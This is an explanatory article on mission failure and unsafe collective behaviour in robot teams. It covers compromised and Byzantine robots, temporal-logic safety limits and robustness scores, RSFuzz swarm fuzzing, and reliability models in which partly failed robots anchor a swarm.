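# Mission failure and unsafe collective behaviour in robot teams under attack

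## Robot teams, their missions and the ways an adversary can disturb them

A robot team is a group of robots that share a mission and depend on one another's position, messages or work to carry it out. For example, ten wheeled robots might patrol a warehouse at night, exchanging their positions and sightings by radio. Their mission is to keep the building's two gates, north and south, under watch until morning. They must not hit a person or drive too close to one, and anyone working in the aisles must always have a clear way out. One robot cannot watch both gates, so success depends on how the ten divide up, and each robot decides where to go partly from what the other nine report.

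Companies already run robot teams in warehouses. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting robot teams from their own compromised members, cites the online grocer Ocado, whose robots cut the longest time to fill an order from over three hours to under 15 minutes. Those robots look like washing machines on wheels and can move at 8 metres a second, so a robot with a control fault can knock over shelving or wreck another robot. REACT Lab's *Resilience in Multi-Robot Coordination* describes surveillance tasks that closely resemble the two-gate patrol, in which a team must keep a set proportion of its robots at each site and leave malicious robots out of the count.

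### What makes a group a team

Robots working in the same place need not depend much on one another. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of resilience in multi-robot systems, distinguishes coordination, cooperation and collaboration, largely by what an extra robot adds. Robots that coordinate only keep out of each other's way and avoid duplicating work. They need not share a goal, and if they are moving boxes, the rate at which they do so grows at best in proportion to the number of robots. Cooperating robots share a goal and achieve more together than they could separately, though often only above some minimum number. Collaboration requires different kinds of robot with complementary abilities, and performance is unsatisfactory until every ability is present.

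The patrol involves each of these dependencies. Its robots must not collide in the aisles. A sighting at the south gate may have to be relayed from robot to robot to reach the guard's desk, and it won't arrive if one robot in the chain is missing. If only two of the ten robots carry cameras that work in the dark, each gate needs one of those two. These dependencies determine how much the loss of a robot harms the team. A group that only coordinates can lose one robot in ten and about a tenth of its output. This is called graceful degradation, which means that the share of performance lost is no greater than the share of robots lost. But losing one relay robot or one night camera may stop the patrol from doing its mission altogether.

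### Who decides where each robot goes

The simplest arrangement is a central planner, a single computer that collects every robot's position and assigns the posts. Li, An and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, write that this design produces better plans for the team as a whole, but that the planner becomes a bottleneck as the team grows and everything stops if it fails. Engineers call this kind of failure a common-cause failure, meaning that several robots fail together because they depend on the same thing, not because the failure spreads from one to another. Industry has mostly accepted that risk. According to *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), industrial multi-robot systems at the time were highly centralised and ran in structured sites where the operator could enforce strict physical security.

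When robots coordinate by exchange between peers, there is no planner, and each robot picks its own post by combining its own sensing with its neighbours' messages. A swarm is a team of this kind, with local sensing and no central controller. The team can usually lose a robot and carry on, but its communication is more complicated. It is also vulnerable in a different way, because a false message changes where a neighbour drives, and the neighbour's movement changes what the next robot does. This is propagation, the passing of a failure or an unsafe action from the robot first disturbed to others that nobody had tampered with. Mixed designs divide the work between a planner and the robots. In the warehouse, a planner might send five robots to each gate at ten o'clock and leave the robots to arrange their own swaps after that.

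Researchers now also use large language models as planners. A language model can turn an instruction such as "watch both gates and check the loading bay every hour" into tasks for particular robots. One model may plan for the whole team, or each robot may have its own model and negotiate with the others in text. In a mixed design, a central model makes the first allocation, and models on the robots check it and request changes. Li and colleagues find the mixed design strongest among the systems they survey. In one comparison they cite, a mixed design succeeded in 82.5% of runs on a benchmark task and a purely peer-to-peer one in 25%. The peer-to-peer design did worse as the team grew, apparently because the dialogue between robots filled the limited space that the models had for text. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, and *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous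 Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison over four scenarios that favoured central communication. Few of the surveyed projects had tested their designs on more than about ten robots, the size of the warehouse patrol.

### How a robot can fail

The easiest fault to describe is a crash. *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering* (2016), a theoretical study of robots that must meet at one point, defines a crashed robot as one that permanently stops acting, and assumes that the other robots cannot detect the crash. In the warehouse, a crashed robot becomes an obstacle in the aisle and leaves its gate with one fewer guard.

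In a partial failure, some of a robot's functions stop while others still influence its teammates. If a patrol robot's motors seize on the way to the south gate but its radio keeps announcing the south gate as its post, the other nine robots will count it as a guard there. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, saw a physical version of this in a flock of ten small robots. A completely dead robot was little more than an obstacle, but one that kept signalling after its motors failed held the flock back.

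A Byzantine robot may behave in any way, including telling different teammates different things. For example, it could tell the robots in the north that it is covering the north gate and those in the south that it is covering the south gate, then drive to neither. The definition also includes the milder faults, such as a robot doing nothing. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* assumes a strong version, in which the Byzantine robots have detailed knowledge of the system, can make any physical movement and can coordinate centrally with one another. It also counts a robot as Byzantine if an adversary has obtained its secret identification keys.

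Robots often cannot tell whether a teammate is malicious or just worn. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) notes that a wrong observation from a dirty sensor is indistinguishable from one sent on purpose. Intent still affects how much harm results, because malicious robots can act together and choose a moment when a healthy-looking teammate happens to be faulty. Prorok and colleagues similarly distinguish untargeted disturbances, such as noise, from targeted ones, which can adapt as the team changes its behaviour. A team can plan for the worst case, but a guarantee against Byzantine robots holds only up to some number of them, F, and a higher F generally requires more communication links or more observers.

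### Where the adversary stands

An adversary outside the team can disturb the signals the robots rely on. Interference blocks their messages, and false positioning signals make a robot compute the wrong location. The result can resemble a partial failure, although nothing on the robot is broken and its program is correctly processing bad input.

An outsider can also disrupt a mission by physically obstructing the robots. For example, a row of pallets can close an aisle, or a vehicle can repeatedly pull up close to a patrol and make one robot after another give way. The robots' own collision avoidance then delays the mission. Checking who sent each message does not help, because the sensors are accurate and every message is true.

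An adversary can attack a team from the inside through a compromised robot, a team member whose actions or messages the adversary controls or has corrupted. Its teammates accept its identity and act on its reports, and it can also physically block or hit things. Gandhi and colleagues examined 34 published protocols for robot teams and found variants of the same weakness in all of them: the group bases its decisions on reports from individual robots, which the other robots often cannot check. For warehouses, they expect late deliveries, blocked paths and misplaced goods. For perimeter patrols, they describe how false reports of approaching intruders can open a gap in the line.

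These positions can shift during an attack. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists false satellite positioning signals, insiders and multi-hop intrusion among the serious risks to drone swarms. In multi-hop intrusion, an attack moves through the swarm's network from one drone to the next, so an adversary who has compromised one robot may go on to compromise others.

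### When the team as a whole has failed

Cluster-wide failure means that the team can no longer do its mission or stay within its safety limits, regardless of how many robots are broken. A ten-robot patrol assigned to two gates has not failed if three robots are broken and the other seven cover both gates safely, but it has failed if all ten are working and stuck at the north gate. A gap of a few seconds while two robots swap posts is harder to classify, so the mission's stated measure of success has to specify in advance how the operator will treat such cases.

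Since the mission and the safety limits are separate tests, a night's patrol can end in four ways.

| | The team stays within its safety limits | The team breaks a safety limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The team watches both gates all night** | Safe success: a robot dies at the south gate and a neighbour takes over its post. | Unsafe success: robots hurry to cover the north gate and stop at both ends of an aisle, with a worker between them. |
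| **The team leaves a gate unwatched** | Safe failure: position signals become unreliable, so the robots pull over, stop and call the guard. | Unsafe failure: all ten robots crowd towards the north gate, one strikes a worker, and the south gate stands empty. |

Unsafe success is easy to miss. In the table's example, each robot may have kept its required distance from the worker, but together the robots blocked the worker's way out. Whether the way out is blocked depends on the joint state, which is the states of all the robots at one moment. Joint behaviour that breaks a safety limit is called unsafe collective behaviour, whether or not any single robot breaks a rule of its own. A formula for such a limit has to refer to several robots at once.

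Single-agent tests give some idea of how often a finished task hides a safety violation. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, had the highest success rate among the planners for embodied agents, and 40.99% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. That figure does not carry over to teams, but some team benchmarks also check how the team reached the final result. *DeCoNav-Act* (2026), a test of robots that move and carry objects together, counts a run as successful only if both the end state and the record of how the team got there meet its conditions. *RoboTeam* (2026), which tests agents that control many robot arms, counts a step as failed if any attempt at it went wrong, for example because an object was dropped, even if a later attempt corrected the error. Neither rule is a full safety test, since a team can trap a worker without dropping anything.

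*LEASH* (2026) classifies a run as harmful if it causes any harm, whether or not the team completes its mission, and classifies the other runs as safe successes or safely incomplete. This seems right for judging safety, but an operator deciding what to repair would also want to know whether the team in a harmful run had lost the gates.

Abandoning a mission can be the best result available. If the patrol's positions have become unreliable, stopping and calling a guard leaves the gates to a human and hurts nobody. But *SafeStage* (2026) warns that a low rate of violations may only mean that the robot rarely acted. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation robots that uses the same four outcomes, therefore considers safe failures alongside the share of runs in which the robot engaged with the task. For teams, *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026)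 weighs collisions against the number of parts that the robots collected and delivered. Stopping can also be dangerous, because ten robots that halt wherever they are may block a fire exit.

### What changes when the unit is a team

An engineer can often trace a single robot's failure to a part or a program, but a team's failure depends on how the robots affect one another, and the damage can exceed the sum of the individual faults. When Gandhi and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 robots, false position reports from 10 compromised members kept the healthy robots away from their destination, including some that had no contact with a compromised one. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* tested two collision-avoidance methods and found that a single piece of false data could push robots off course or even make them collide. The failure may also be visible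 only at group level. For example, if each half of a ten-robot patrol records the other half as covering the south gate, every robot's log looks normal even though no robot is at the gate.

In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a short position paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Imani and Lan (2026) draw on cases of this sort to define team failure as a loss of coordination integrity. By this they mean the consistency of the robots' local beliefs, the credibility of the information they exchange, and the stability of their commitments when the team allocates tasks, keeps paths apart or sets timings. A team can lose all of this while every robot is in working order. They argue that designers build distributed teams to tolerate small disagreements, and that an adversary can exploit this tolerance with disturbances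 that each look plausible locally and arrive during a handover or a change of plan. In the warehouse, the weak moment might be a swap at the south gate. The departing robot receives a message that its relief has arrived, the relief receives a message that its post has moved, and each acts correctly on what it received. Imani and Lan conclude that assurance has to cover the team's coordination as well as each robot's reliability.

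Imani and Lan's definition is a useful list of things to check, but it describes a condition inside the team, whereas cluster-wide failure describes a result. Either can occur without the other. If pallets block the only aisle to the north gate, ten robots can agree fully, send true messages and hold firm commitments while the gate goes unwatched. A patrol with spare robots may disagree about who has which post and still have a robot at each gate. Imani and Lan also report no experiments, so their claim that teams under this kind of attack lose coherence abruptly, while ordinary faults degrade a mission gradually, remains a hypothesis.

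## When a group is unsafe although each robot keeps its own rules

Suppose the warehouse's two gates are also the workers' emergency exits, and clearing an exit takes two robots, one to hold the gate open and one to stop the traffic outside. The operator therefore adds a safety limit to the patrol's mission, which requires at least two robots at each gate at all times. Each robot also has its own rule, which lets it leave for the charger when its battery is low. Three robots are at the north gate when two of them run low and leave to charge. Neither has broken its own rule, but only one robot remains at the gate, so the team has broken its safety limit.

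### Safe joint states

*An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) represents the joint state of a team as a list, X = (x1, x2, …, xN), with one entry for each robot. For the patrol, an entry might be "north gate", "south gate" or "charger". The safe joint states are the lists that break none of the team's safety limits, and the team is safe for the night if its joint state never leaves that set.

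Checking each robot separately usually accepts more joint states than are safe. Each of the ten robots may be at either gate or at the charger, so the separate checks accept all 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. In 12,177 of these, about one in five, at least one gate has fewer than two robots, which leaves 46,872 safe states. The separate checks cannot exclude the unsafe states because the limit applies to the number of robots at a gate, which cannot be determined from one robot's position.

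Sometimes the two sets are the same. If the only limit is that no robot may enter the paint store, the team is safe exactly when each robot stays out. The same can be true of keeping robots apart, as long as each robot's rule refers to its neighbours. *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (2024) assumes that the system is safe if and only if every robot is individually safe, but it counts a robot as safe from collision only if its nearest neighbour is at least a minimum distance away. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) derives team safety from local rules under several conditions, including that the distance rule between two agents is the same for both and that each agent can observe what it needs to follow that rule.

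A minimum count is harder to turn into rules for single robots. The operator could change the charging rule so that a robot may leave only if at least two others will remain. But when three robots are at the gate, each sees two others, so if two leave at the same time, both have kept the rule and only one robot is left. To prevent this, the robots have to take turns, perhaps by asking a planner for permission, and the safety of the exit then depends on that communication working.

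Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, similarly conclude that software agents that are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely in a group. Their agents are language models that run programs, and an agent is unsafe if it ever outputs a request to run a dangerous one, so their proof does not directly apply to robots at gates. They also argue that no general algorithm can decide whether such agents are safe. Safety is easier to check in the simplified patrol because an engineer can list all its joint states, although each extra robot triples the length of the list.

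### What someone must observe to see the hazard

Some group hazards are visible to anyone watching two robots, while others require a view of the whole team or a record over time.

*RoboFactory* (Qin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes four robots that work together to photograph a steak. One grasps the steak, two lift the camera and the fourth presses the shutter. The two lifting the camera could collide even if each follows a path that would be safe without the other. To predict the collision, an observer needs to know both robots' positions at the same moment.

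Other hazards depend on the number of robots in one place. There may be too few at a post, as at the north gate, or too few to carry a load. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), lists a study of foraging robots in which each object takes three robots to carry. Too many robots can also be a hazard, since a worker may be able to squeeze past three in a narrow passage but not past five.

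A team can also split into groups that cannot reach each other by radio. For example, drones searching a valley might end up on both sides of a ridge, so a warning sent from one side never reaches the other. Only a map of all the links shows the split; a count of each robot's neighbours does not. If ten robots split into two groups of five, every robot may still have four neighbours in range.

*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) looked for such splits in the alpha algorithm, a simple method by which robots with short-range radios try to stay together. In model checking, a program explores every possible run of a simplified model. The checker found that a swarm of three robots on a five-by-five grid could fail to reconnect. This finding depends on the model, though. Two simplified versions of the algorithm gave different results, and the study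 did not settle whether either was wrong. The researchers allowed up to five days for each check, and adding robots increased the time more than enlarging the grid did.

Some hazards depend on the order of events. If one robot passes a crate to another and lets go before the second has gripped it, the crate falls. A photograph taken just before or just after the release may look normal, so the observer needs a record of both the release and the grip on the same clock. Similarly, if a robot leaves a gate before its relief arrives, the observer needs a record of both the departure and the arrival on the same clock.

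The last kind is circular waiting, or deadlock. Four robots reach the crossing of two aisles at once, and each gives way to the robot on its right. None moves, although none has broken the right-of-way rule. If the crossing is on an escape route, people cannot get through. Each robot's log shows a correct stop. To find the fault, an observer has to know which robot each one is waiting for and follow the chain until it returns to the first robot.

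### The gate rule in temporal logic

Engineers write such limits in temporal logic so that a computer can check them against a record of the team's movements. Temporal logic adds words for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) starts from atomic propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements such as "the robot is in the lab", and adds two operators, "next" and "until". "p until q", written p U q, means that q becomes true at some point and that p is true at every step before then.

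Two more operators follow from "until". F p means that p is true now or at some later time, and engineers read it as "eventually p". G p means that p is true now and at all later times, or "always p", which is the same as saying that "not p" never happens. If N is the number of robots at the north gate and S the number at the south gate, the gate rule is

G (N ≥ 2 ∧ S ≥ 2)

where ∧ means "and". Small changes to such a formula can matter a great deal. G F (N ≥ 2) means that at every moment there is still a time to come when two robots are at the north gate. A patrol could satisfy it while leaving the gate empty for hours between visits.

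Signal temporal logic, a later extension, works with measured quantities such as distances and lets the writer attach time limits, so F[0,60] means "within 60 seconds". With ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if … then", each of the hazards above has a short formula:

| Hazard | Rule in words | Rule in temporal logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | The two closest robots are never less than half a metre apart. | G (d ≥ 0.5) |
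| Count | The passage never holds more than three robots. | G (P ≤ 3) |
| Network | A team that splits is connected again within 30 seconds. | G (split ⇒ F[0,30] connected) |
| Order in time | The departing robot does not leave before its relief arrives. | (¬leave) U arrive |
| Circular waiting | A robot that asks to cross gets across within a minute. | G (ask ⇒ F[0,60] cross) |

The last rule needs a time limit to be testable. If it required only that the robot eventually cross, no finite recording could prove a violation, because the robot might still cross after the recording ended.

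These formulas also require someone to compute d, P and the team's connections from the joint state first. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that signal temporal logic cannot by itself specify how agents interact in space, and uses an extension called STREL to do so.

### The robustness score

A formula is either satisfied or violated, but engineers often also want to know by how much the team kept or broke a rule. The robustness score measures this margin. In the standard definition, given by Tumova and colleagues, the score of a simple condition is the measured value minus the threshold, so N ≥ 2 scores N − 2. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, because a pair of conditions is only as secure as the weaker one. For the same reason, "always" takes the smallest score over time, while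 "eventually" takes the largest.

Here are six readings from the north gate, taken a minute apart, against the minimum of two:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots at the north gate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Margin | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

"Always at least two" scores −2, the worst margin, because the gate was two robots short in the fifth minute. "Eventually at least two" would score +1, the best margin. If the south gate's worst margin over the same period was +1, the rule for both gates scores −2, the smaller of the two gates' scores. A margin of zero, as in minutes three and six, means that the team had exactly the minimum number of robots at the gate.

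The score is useful before anything goes wrong. A gate that always has four robots and a gate that always has exactly two both pass, but their scores are +2 and 0, and a single breakdown would put the second gate in violation. However, the score is based only on the readings taken, so with one reading a minute it may miss a twenty-second gap during a swap.

### Logics that count robots

In a logic without counting, the statement that at least two of ten robots are at the north gate has to be written as a list of 45 alternatives, one for each pair of robots. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) replaces such lists with the expression [p, m], which means that at least m robots satisfy p. The rule that at least two robots must always be at each gate becomes G ([north, 2] ∧ [south, 2]), and a limit of three robots in the passage becomes G ¬[passage,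 4].

In their more general logic, p can itself be a statement about time, so the writer has to decide whether the robots must act together. G F [north, 2] requires two robots to be at the gate at the same moment, again and again, while [G F north, 2] requires only that two robots each keep coming back, even if they never meet there. If clearing an exit takes two robots at once, the second formula does not guarantee that the exit can be cleared.

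Sahin and colleagues also worked on timing. A planner that assumes the robots move in perfect sync can let a relief guard arrive in the same step as the old guard leaves. If the relief is one step late, the number of guards drops to one, although both robots are following their assigned routes. Their method sets a limit on how many steps the robots can drift apart and looks for routes that keep the rule for every drift within that limit. They report planning for hundreds of robots when the robots have identical dynamics and the rules are written in a simpler version of the logic.

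Counting can also reduce the computation needed for verification. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked a smaller abstract model instead of the full one, which is possible because the robots in a swarm behave identically. The result holds for a swarm of any size. They tried the method on the alpha algorithm. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) uses the same [p, m] expressions for teams whose movements are partly random, with goals such as "eventually at least half the agents satisfy p".

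*STL-GO* (2025) counts from the position of each robot. A rule might be that every robot has at least three neighbours within radio range that have enough charge, and one formula can refer to several networks, such as who can see whom and who can talk to whom. Paul and colleagues, who developed scores for this logic, show what the usual minimums and maximums leave out when the rule is "at least three neighbours":

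- A robot with exactly three good neighbours can score the same as one with five, though the second can afford to lose two.
- The score treats a neighbour one centimetre out of range like one ten metres out.
- If nine robots have a margin of +10 and the tenth has −0.01, the team scores −0.01.

The third result is correct as a safety verdict, since one robot did break the rule, but it describes the team poorly for an engineer deciding what to repair. Paul and colleagues therefore compare the usual score with a signed deficit, which measures a surplus or shortfall in robots as in the gate example, and with a hybrid that combines both kinds of information. Their framework can also record which robots contributed to the result and when. They prove that a new score agrees with the yes-or-no verdict if the score is never negative when the number of qualifying neighbours is within the required range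 and always negative when that number is outside it.

### RSFuzz: using scores to find failures

Fuzzing tests software by running it many times with varied inputs until something fails. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to drone swarms and uses robustness scores to choose the next input. It defines five rules in signal temporal logic. Four require each drone to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, stay below a speed limit, stay below an acceleration limit, and stay within a set range of distances from nearby drones. The fifth requires the swarm's average position to keep getting closer to the goal. For each drone, the tool takes the margins by which the five rules are met or broken, divides them by the largest, and adds the results. It then averages these sums over all drones to get the swarm's score.

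The disturbance in each test is an extra drone that flies close to the swarm without touching it. The tool simulates several positions for the extra drone, picks the one that lowers the swarm's score most, and repeats this until the mission fails or ends. A mission counts as failed if a drone hits an obstacle, two swarm drones collide, or the mission takes more than twice its normal time.

Zhou and colleagues tested three published swarm algorithms in simulation, for flying in formation, search and rescue, and visiting three destinations in turn. Swarm sizes ranged from 4 to 20. Without disturbance, 2% to 6% of missions failed, in samples of 50. With one disturbing drone, the failure rate over 2,000 missions per setting ranged from 52% for the smallest swarm on the three-destination task to 99.5% for twenty rescue drones. A second version of the tool caused failures even more often, but it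 lets the disturbing drone jump instantly to a new position, which no real drone can do.

To see whether the score helped, Zhou and colleagues switched off parts of the tool for a formation of four drones. Random disturbance caused 278 failures in 2,000 missions. Using the score to choose positions raised this to 514, and aiming at the drone with the most influence on its neighbours, without the score, caused 373 failures. Using both caused 1,803, so most of the gain came from the combination, at least for this algorithm and swarm size. An earlier tool, SwarmFlawFinder, caused 1,521 failures in the same setting. Across the three algorithms, SwarmFlawFinder found 27 distinct flaws and the one-drone version of RSFuzz found 35, although the researchers had to rebuild SwarmFlawFinder for the rescue algorithm.

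One of the failures, which also occurred with real drones, shows how a group can be unsafe even when each component works as designed. In the formation algorithm, one component assigns each drone a place without considering obstacles, and another steers the drone around anything nearby. When the disturbing drone occupied one drone's assigned place, that drone swerved away, as it should, but flew into the path of a second drone and the two collided. In simulation, collisions between drones made up 10% of this algorithm's failures with four drones and 68% with eight.

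The scores also led the search away from some failures. SwarmFlawFinder found three flaws in the formation algorithm that made the swarm stall or slow down, and RSFuzz found none of them. Zhou and colleagues explain that the course was full of obstacles, so the obstacle margin dominated the sum and the drones crashed before they could run late. They suggest giving progress more weight. The printed formula for progress may be part of the problem. It gives a lower value when the swarm gets closer to its goal, so a tool that looks for low scores would favour disturbances that help the swarm. The formula for spacing also looks wrong, because it takes the larger of the two margins where the standard definition takes the smaller, so two drones that touch would still score well. These may be misprints that do not appear in the released code.

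### Objections to the definition and to the scores

A joint state is unsafe when it breaks a stated limit, whether or not anyone was surprised by it. People often call unsafe group behaviour "emergent", meaning that a pattern appears in the group that is in no single robot's program. But designers sometimes want emergent behaviour. The alpha algorithm, for example, is meant to keep a swarm together without a leader or map. A joint state can also be unsafe without being emergent, as when a central planner sends nine robots to the north gate and one to the south.

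This makes the definition depend on somebody having stated the limit. For example, the designer of the rescue algorithm in RSFuzz had not treated collisions between drones as a failure and had given the drones no way to avoid one another. All the drones took off from the same point, and in the first 200 tests every failed mission failed because drones collided. Zhou and colleagues then excluded these collisions from both the score and the list of failures for this algorithm. That was fair to the original design, but it means that the 99.5% figure covers only delays and crashes into obstacles, and a swarm whose drones hit each other could still pass.

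A partial remedy is to learn rules from examples. Tumova and colleagues cite several methods that derive temporal-logic formulas from recordings of good and sometimes bad behaviour. But if nobody was working in the aisles on the recorded nights, no learned rule will protect a worker's way out. RSFuzz has a similar weakness because its rules were extracted by hand from normal missions. It seems safer to record every collision and injury separately, whatever the scores are, and to treat any harm that no rule covers as evidence of a missing rule.

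Adding margins together also causes a problem, because the sum depends on the units. Suppose that the north gate is one robot short, a margin of −1, while the nearest robot is 0.4 metres further from a worker than it has to be. The sum is −0.6, which looks like a violation. If the distance is measured in centimetres, the second margin is 40 and the sum is +39, which looks safe even though the situation is the same. RSFuzz scales its margins before adding them, but a good margin on one rule can still cancel a violation of another. That is acceptable for guiding a search, because the tool decides separately whether a mission has failed, but it would not be acceptable as a safety verdict.

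Taking the minimum avoids the false pass, since one negative margin makes the result negative in any unit. But the choice of unit can still change which rule looks worst. A gate that is one robot short looks worse than a distance that is 0.3 metres short, but better than the same distance shortfall written as 30 centimetres. The simplest fix is to report each margin separately and call the team safe only if none is negative. An operator who needs a single number has to decide how much lost distance from a person is as bad as one missing robot at an exit, which no measurement can settle.

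The minimum over time also ignores duration. The gate that went 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2 scores −2, and so does a gate that stood empty for all six minutes. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by scoring recovery. After a violation, the system must recover within a time α and then keep the rule for at least a time β. Suppose the operator sets α to three minutes and β to ten. The gate was short of robots in minutes four and five and recovered in minute six, so it took two minutes and had one to spare. If it then keeps its two robots for fifteen minutes, it exceeds the second requirement by five, and its score is the pair (+1, +5). If the robots leave again after six minutes, the score is (+1, −4).

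Chen and colleagues deliberately keep the two numbers separate and let the user decide which score is better. A score of (2, 5) means greater durability, while (3, 3) means faster recovery. They tested the method on a delivery drone and on a flock. It suits limits that a team can break briefly without hurting anyone, such as the gate minimum on a night when nobody needs the exit. A rule against hitting people still needs the "always" operator, because no recovery time is acceptable.

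## Why partly failed robots can make a larger team less reliable

A safety limit that allows time for recovery is only useful if the team does recover. Engineers usually expect it to because a team has spare robots. If one robot on the patrol breaks down, nine others can take over its post. Suppose that each of N robots fails during the night with probability p, independently of the others, and that the team fails only if every robot does. The probability that all N fail is p multiplied by itself N times, so the team's reliability, meaning the probability that it gets through the night, is

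R = 1 − p^N

With p = 0.1, one robot has a reliability of 0.9, two have 0.99 and three have 0.999. By this formula, every extra robot makes the team more reliable.

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) call this model simplistic because it assumes that the team still works when only one robot does. The patrol needs at least four working robots, two at each gate. The formula also leaves out failures with a common cause, such as a bad software update.

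### When the task needs several working robots

The usual correction is the k-out-of-N model, in which the team works as long as at least k of its N robots do. Let q be the probability that one robot is still working at time t. If robots fail at a constant average rate, q = e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time before failure. The probability that a particular set of i robots works while the other N − i have failed is q^i (1 − q)^(N−i). There are C(N, i) such sets, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. Adding up every case with at least k working robots gives

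R = Σ C(N, i) q^i (1 − q)^(N−i), for i from k to N

With k = 1, this is the same as the first formula. A higher k can make the system much less reliable. NASA's *Binomial k out of n successes* gives the example of a spacecraft with four gyros, each with a reliability of about 0.775, of which at least two must work. The system's reliability is 0.962. If one gyro were enough, it would be 0.997, so requiring a second makes failure about 15 times as likely.

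Still, this model alone does not imply that large teams are unreliable. If each patrol robot has a one in ten chance of failing, the probability that fewer than four of the ten survive is about nine in a million, and an eleventh robot would reduce it further. A larger team is less reliable only if k grows with the team or the failed robots interfere with the others.

### Which faults do the most harm

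Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effects analysis to look for harmful faults. In this standard method, engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out how each failure affects the whole system. The swarm they studied is designed to surround a target, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Its robots have no map and do not know their positions. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it turns round if too few of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. This rule keeps the swarm together. Robots that sense the target apply the rule more strictly than the rest, and this difference draws the swarm towards the target.

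The analysis covers six faults: in the motors, the radio, the avoidance sensors, the target sensor, the control system, or everything at once. It pairs each with five group behaviours, such as staying together, moving to the target and surrounding it. Of the 30 combinations, 15 have no effect on the swarm and nine have a minor one, such as a lost robot wandering about. The other six have the same serious effect, which Winfield and Nembrini call anchoring. A robot can no longer move but its radio still works, so its neighbours try to stay in contact with it and the swarm struggles to leave. Although total failure is the worst fault for the robot, it is the least serious for the swarm, because a robot without power drops out of the network and becomes an obstacle to steer around.

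Anchoring may be more common than the count of six out of 30 suggests, because that count is not a probability and Winfield and Nembrini expect the motor drive to be the least reliable part of the robot. Their analysis is qualitative and assumes that under about 5% of the swarm is faulty.

To estimate the effect on reliability, they gave each robot two ways to fail. It becomes immobile but stays active with probability a, and dies completely with probability d. They assumed that one immobile robot is enough to stop the swarm, while dead robots stop it only if all of them are dead. The probability that no robot is immobile but active is (1 − a)^N. That includes the case in which every robot is dead, which has to be subtracted:

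R = (1 − a)^N − d^N

Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them fail completely but more likely that at least one becomes an anchor. With d = 0.1 and a = 0.001, reliability peaks at about 0.996 with three or four robots, then falls to 0.990 with ten and 0.905 with a hundred. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking this result at face value, and their simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull free of an anchor.

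### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield later measured how strongly an anchor holds a swarm, using ten small laboratory robots called e-pucks that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot flashes infrared light and uses its neighbours' flashes to estimate the swarm's centre. It steers away from anything too close, and if it has not needed to do so for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre. Its beacon sensor detects whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the light's direction. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference moves the whole swarm towards the beacon. One robot cannot find the beacon alone, and in the trials it took at least five.

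Under this design, a robot whose motors have failed can hold the swarm back. It still flashes, so its neighbours include it in their estimate of the centre and keep turning back towards it. The swarm escapes only if its drift towards the beacon overcomes that attraction. A robot without power does not flash, so the others steer around it as an obstacle and move on.

Bjerknes and Winfield define the self-repair time as the time from the failure until all the moving robots have got away from the failed one. The swarm leaves the failed robot behind rather than repairing it. The baseline in the table is the time the swarm would need to pass a failed robot that did not slow it down. Each row covers ten runs.

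| Fault | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation | Delay beyond the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s | – |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s | 59 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s | 125 s |
| One robot with dead motors | 879 s | 417 s | 551 s |
| Two robots with dead motors | 1,279 s | not given | 951 s |

The delay from one dead robot is smaller than the normal variation between runs, so it could be due to chance. The delay from one robot with dead motors is about nine times as long, which is too large to be explained by chance. With two robots with dead motors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and the mean time of 1,279 seconds presumably leaves out the other four.

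Healthy robots were sometimes left behind too. In one run with a single motor failure, a working robot kept circling the failed one after the others had escaped. With two motor failures, up to three healthy robots stayed behind, even in runs where the swarm reached the beacon. A swarm that starts with ten robots and needs five cannot lose many this way.

### Why recovery takes longer in a larger swarm

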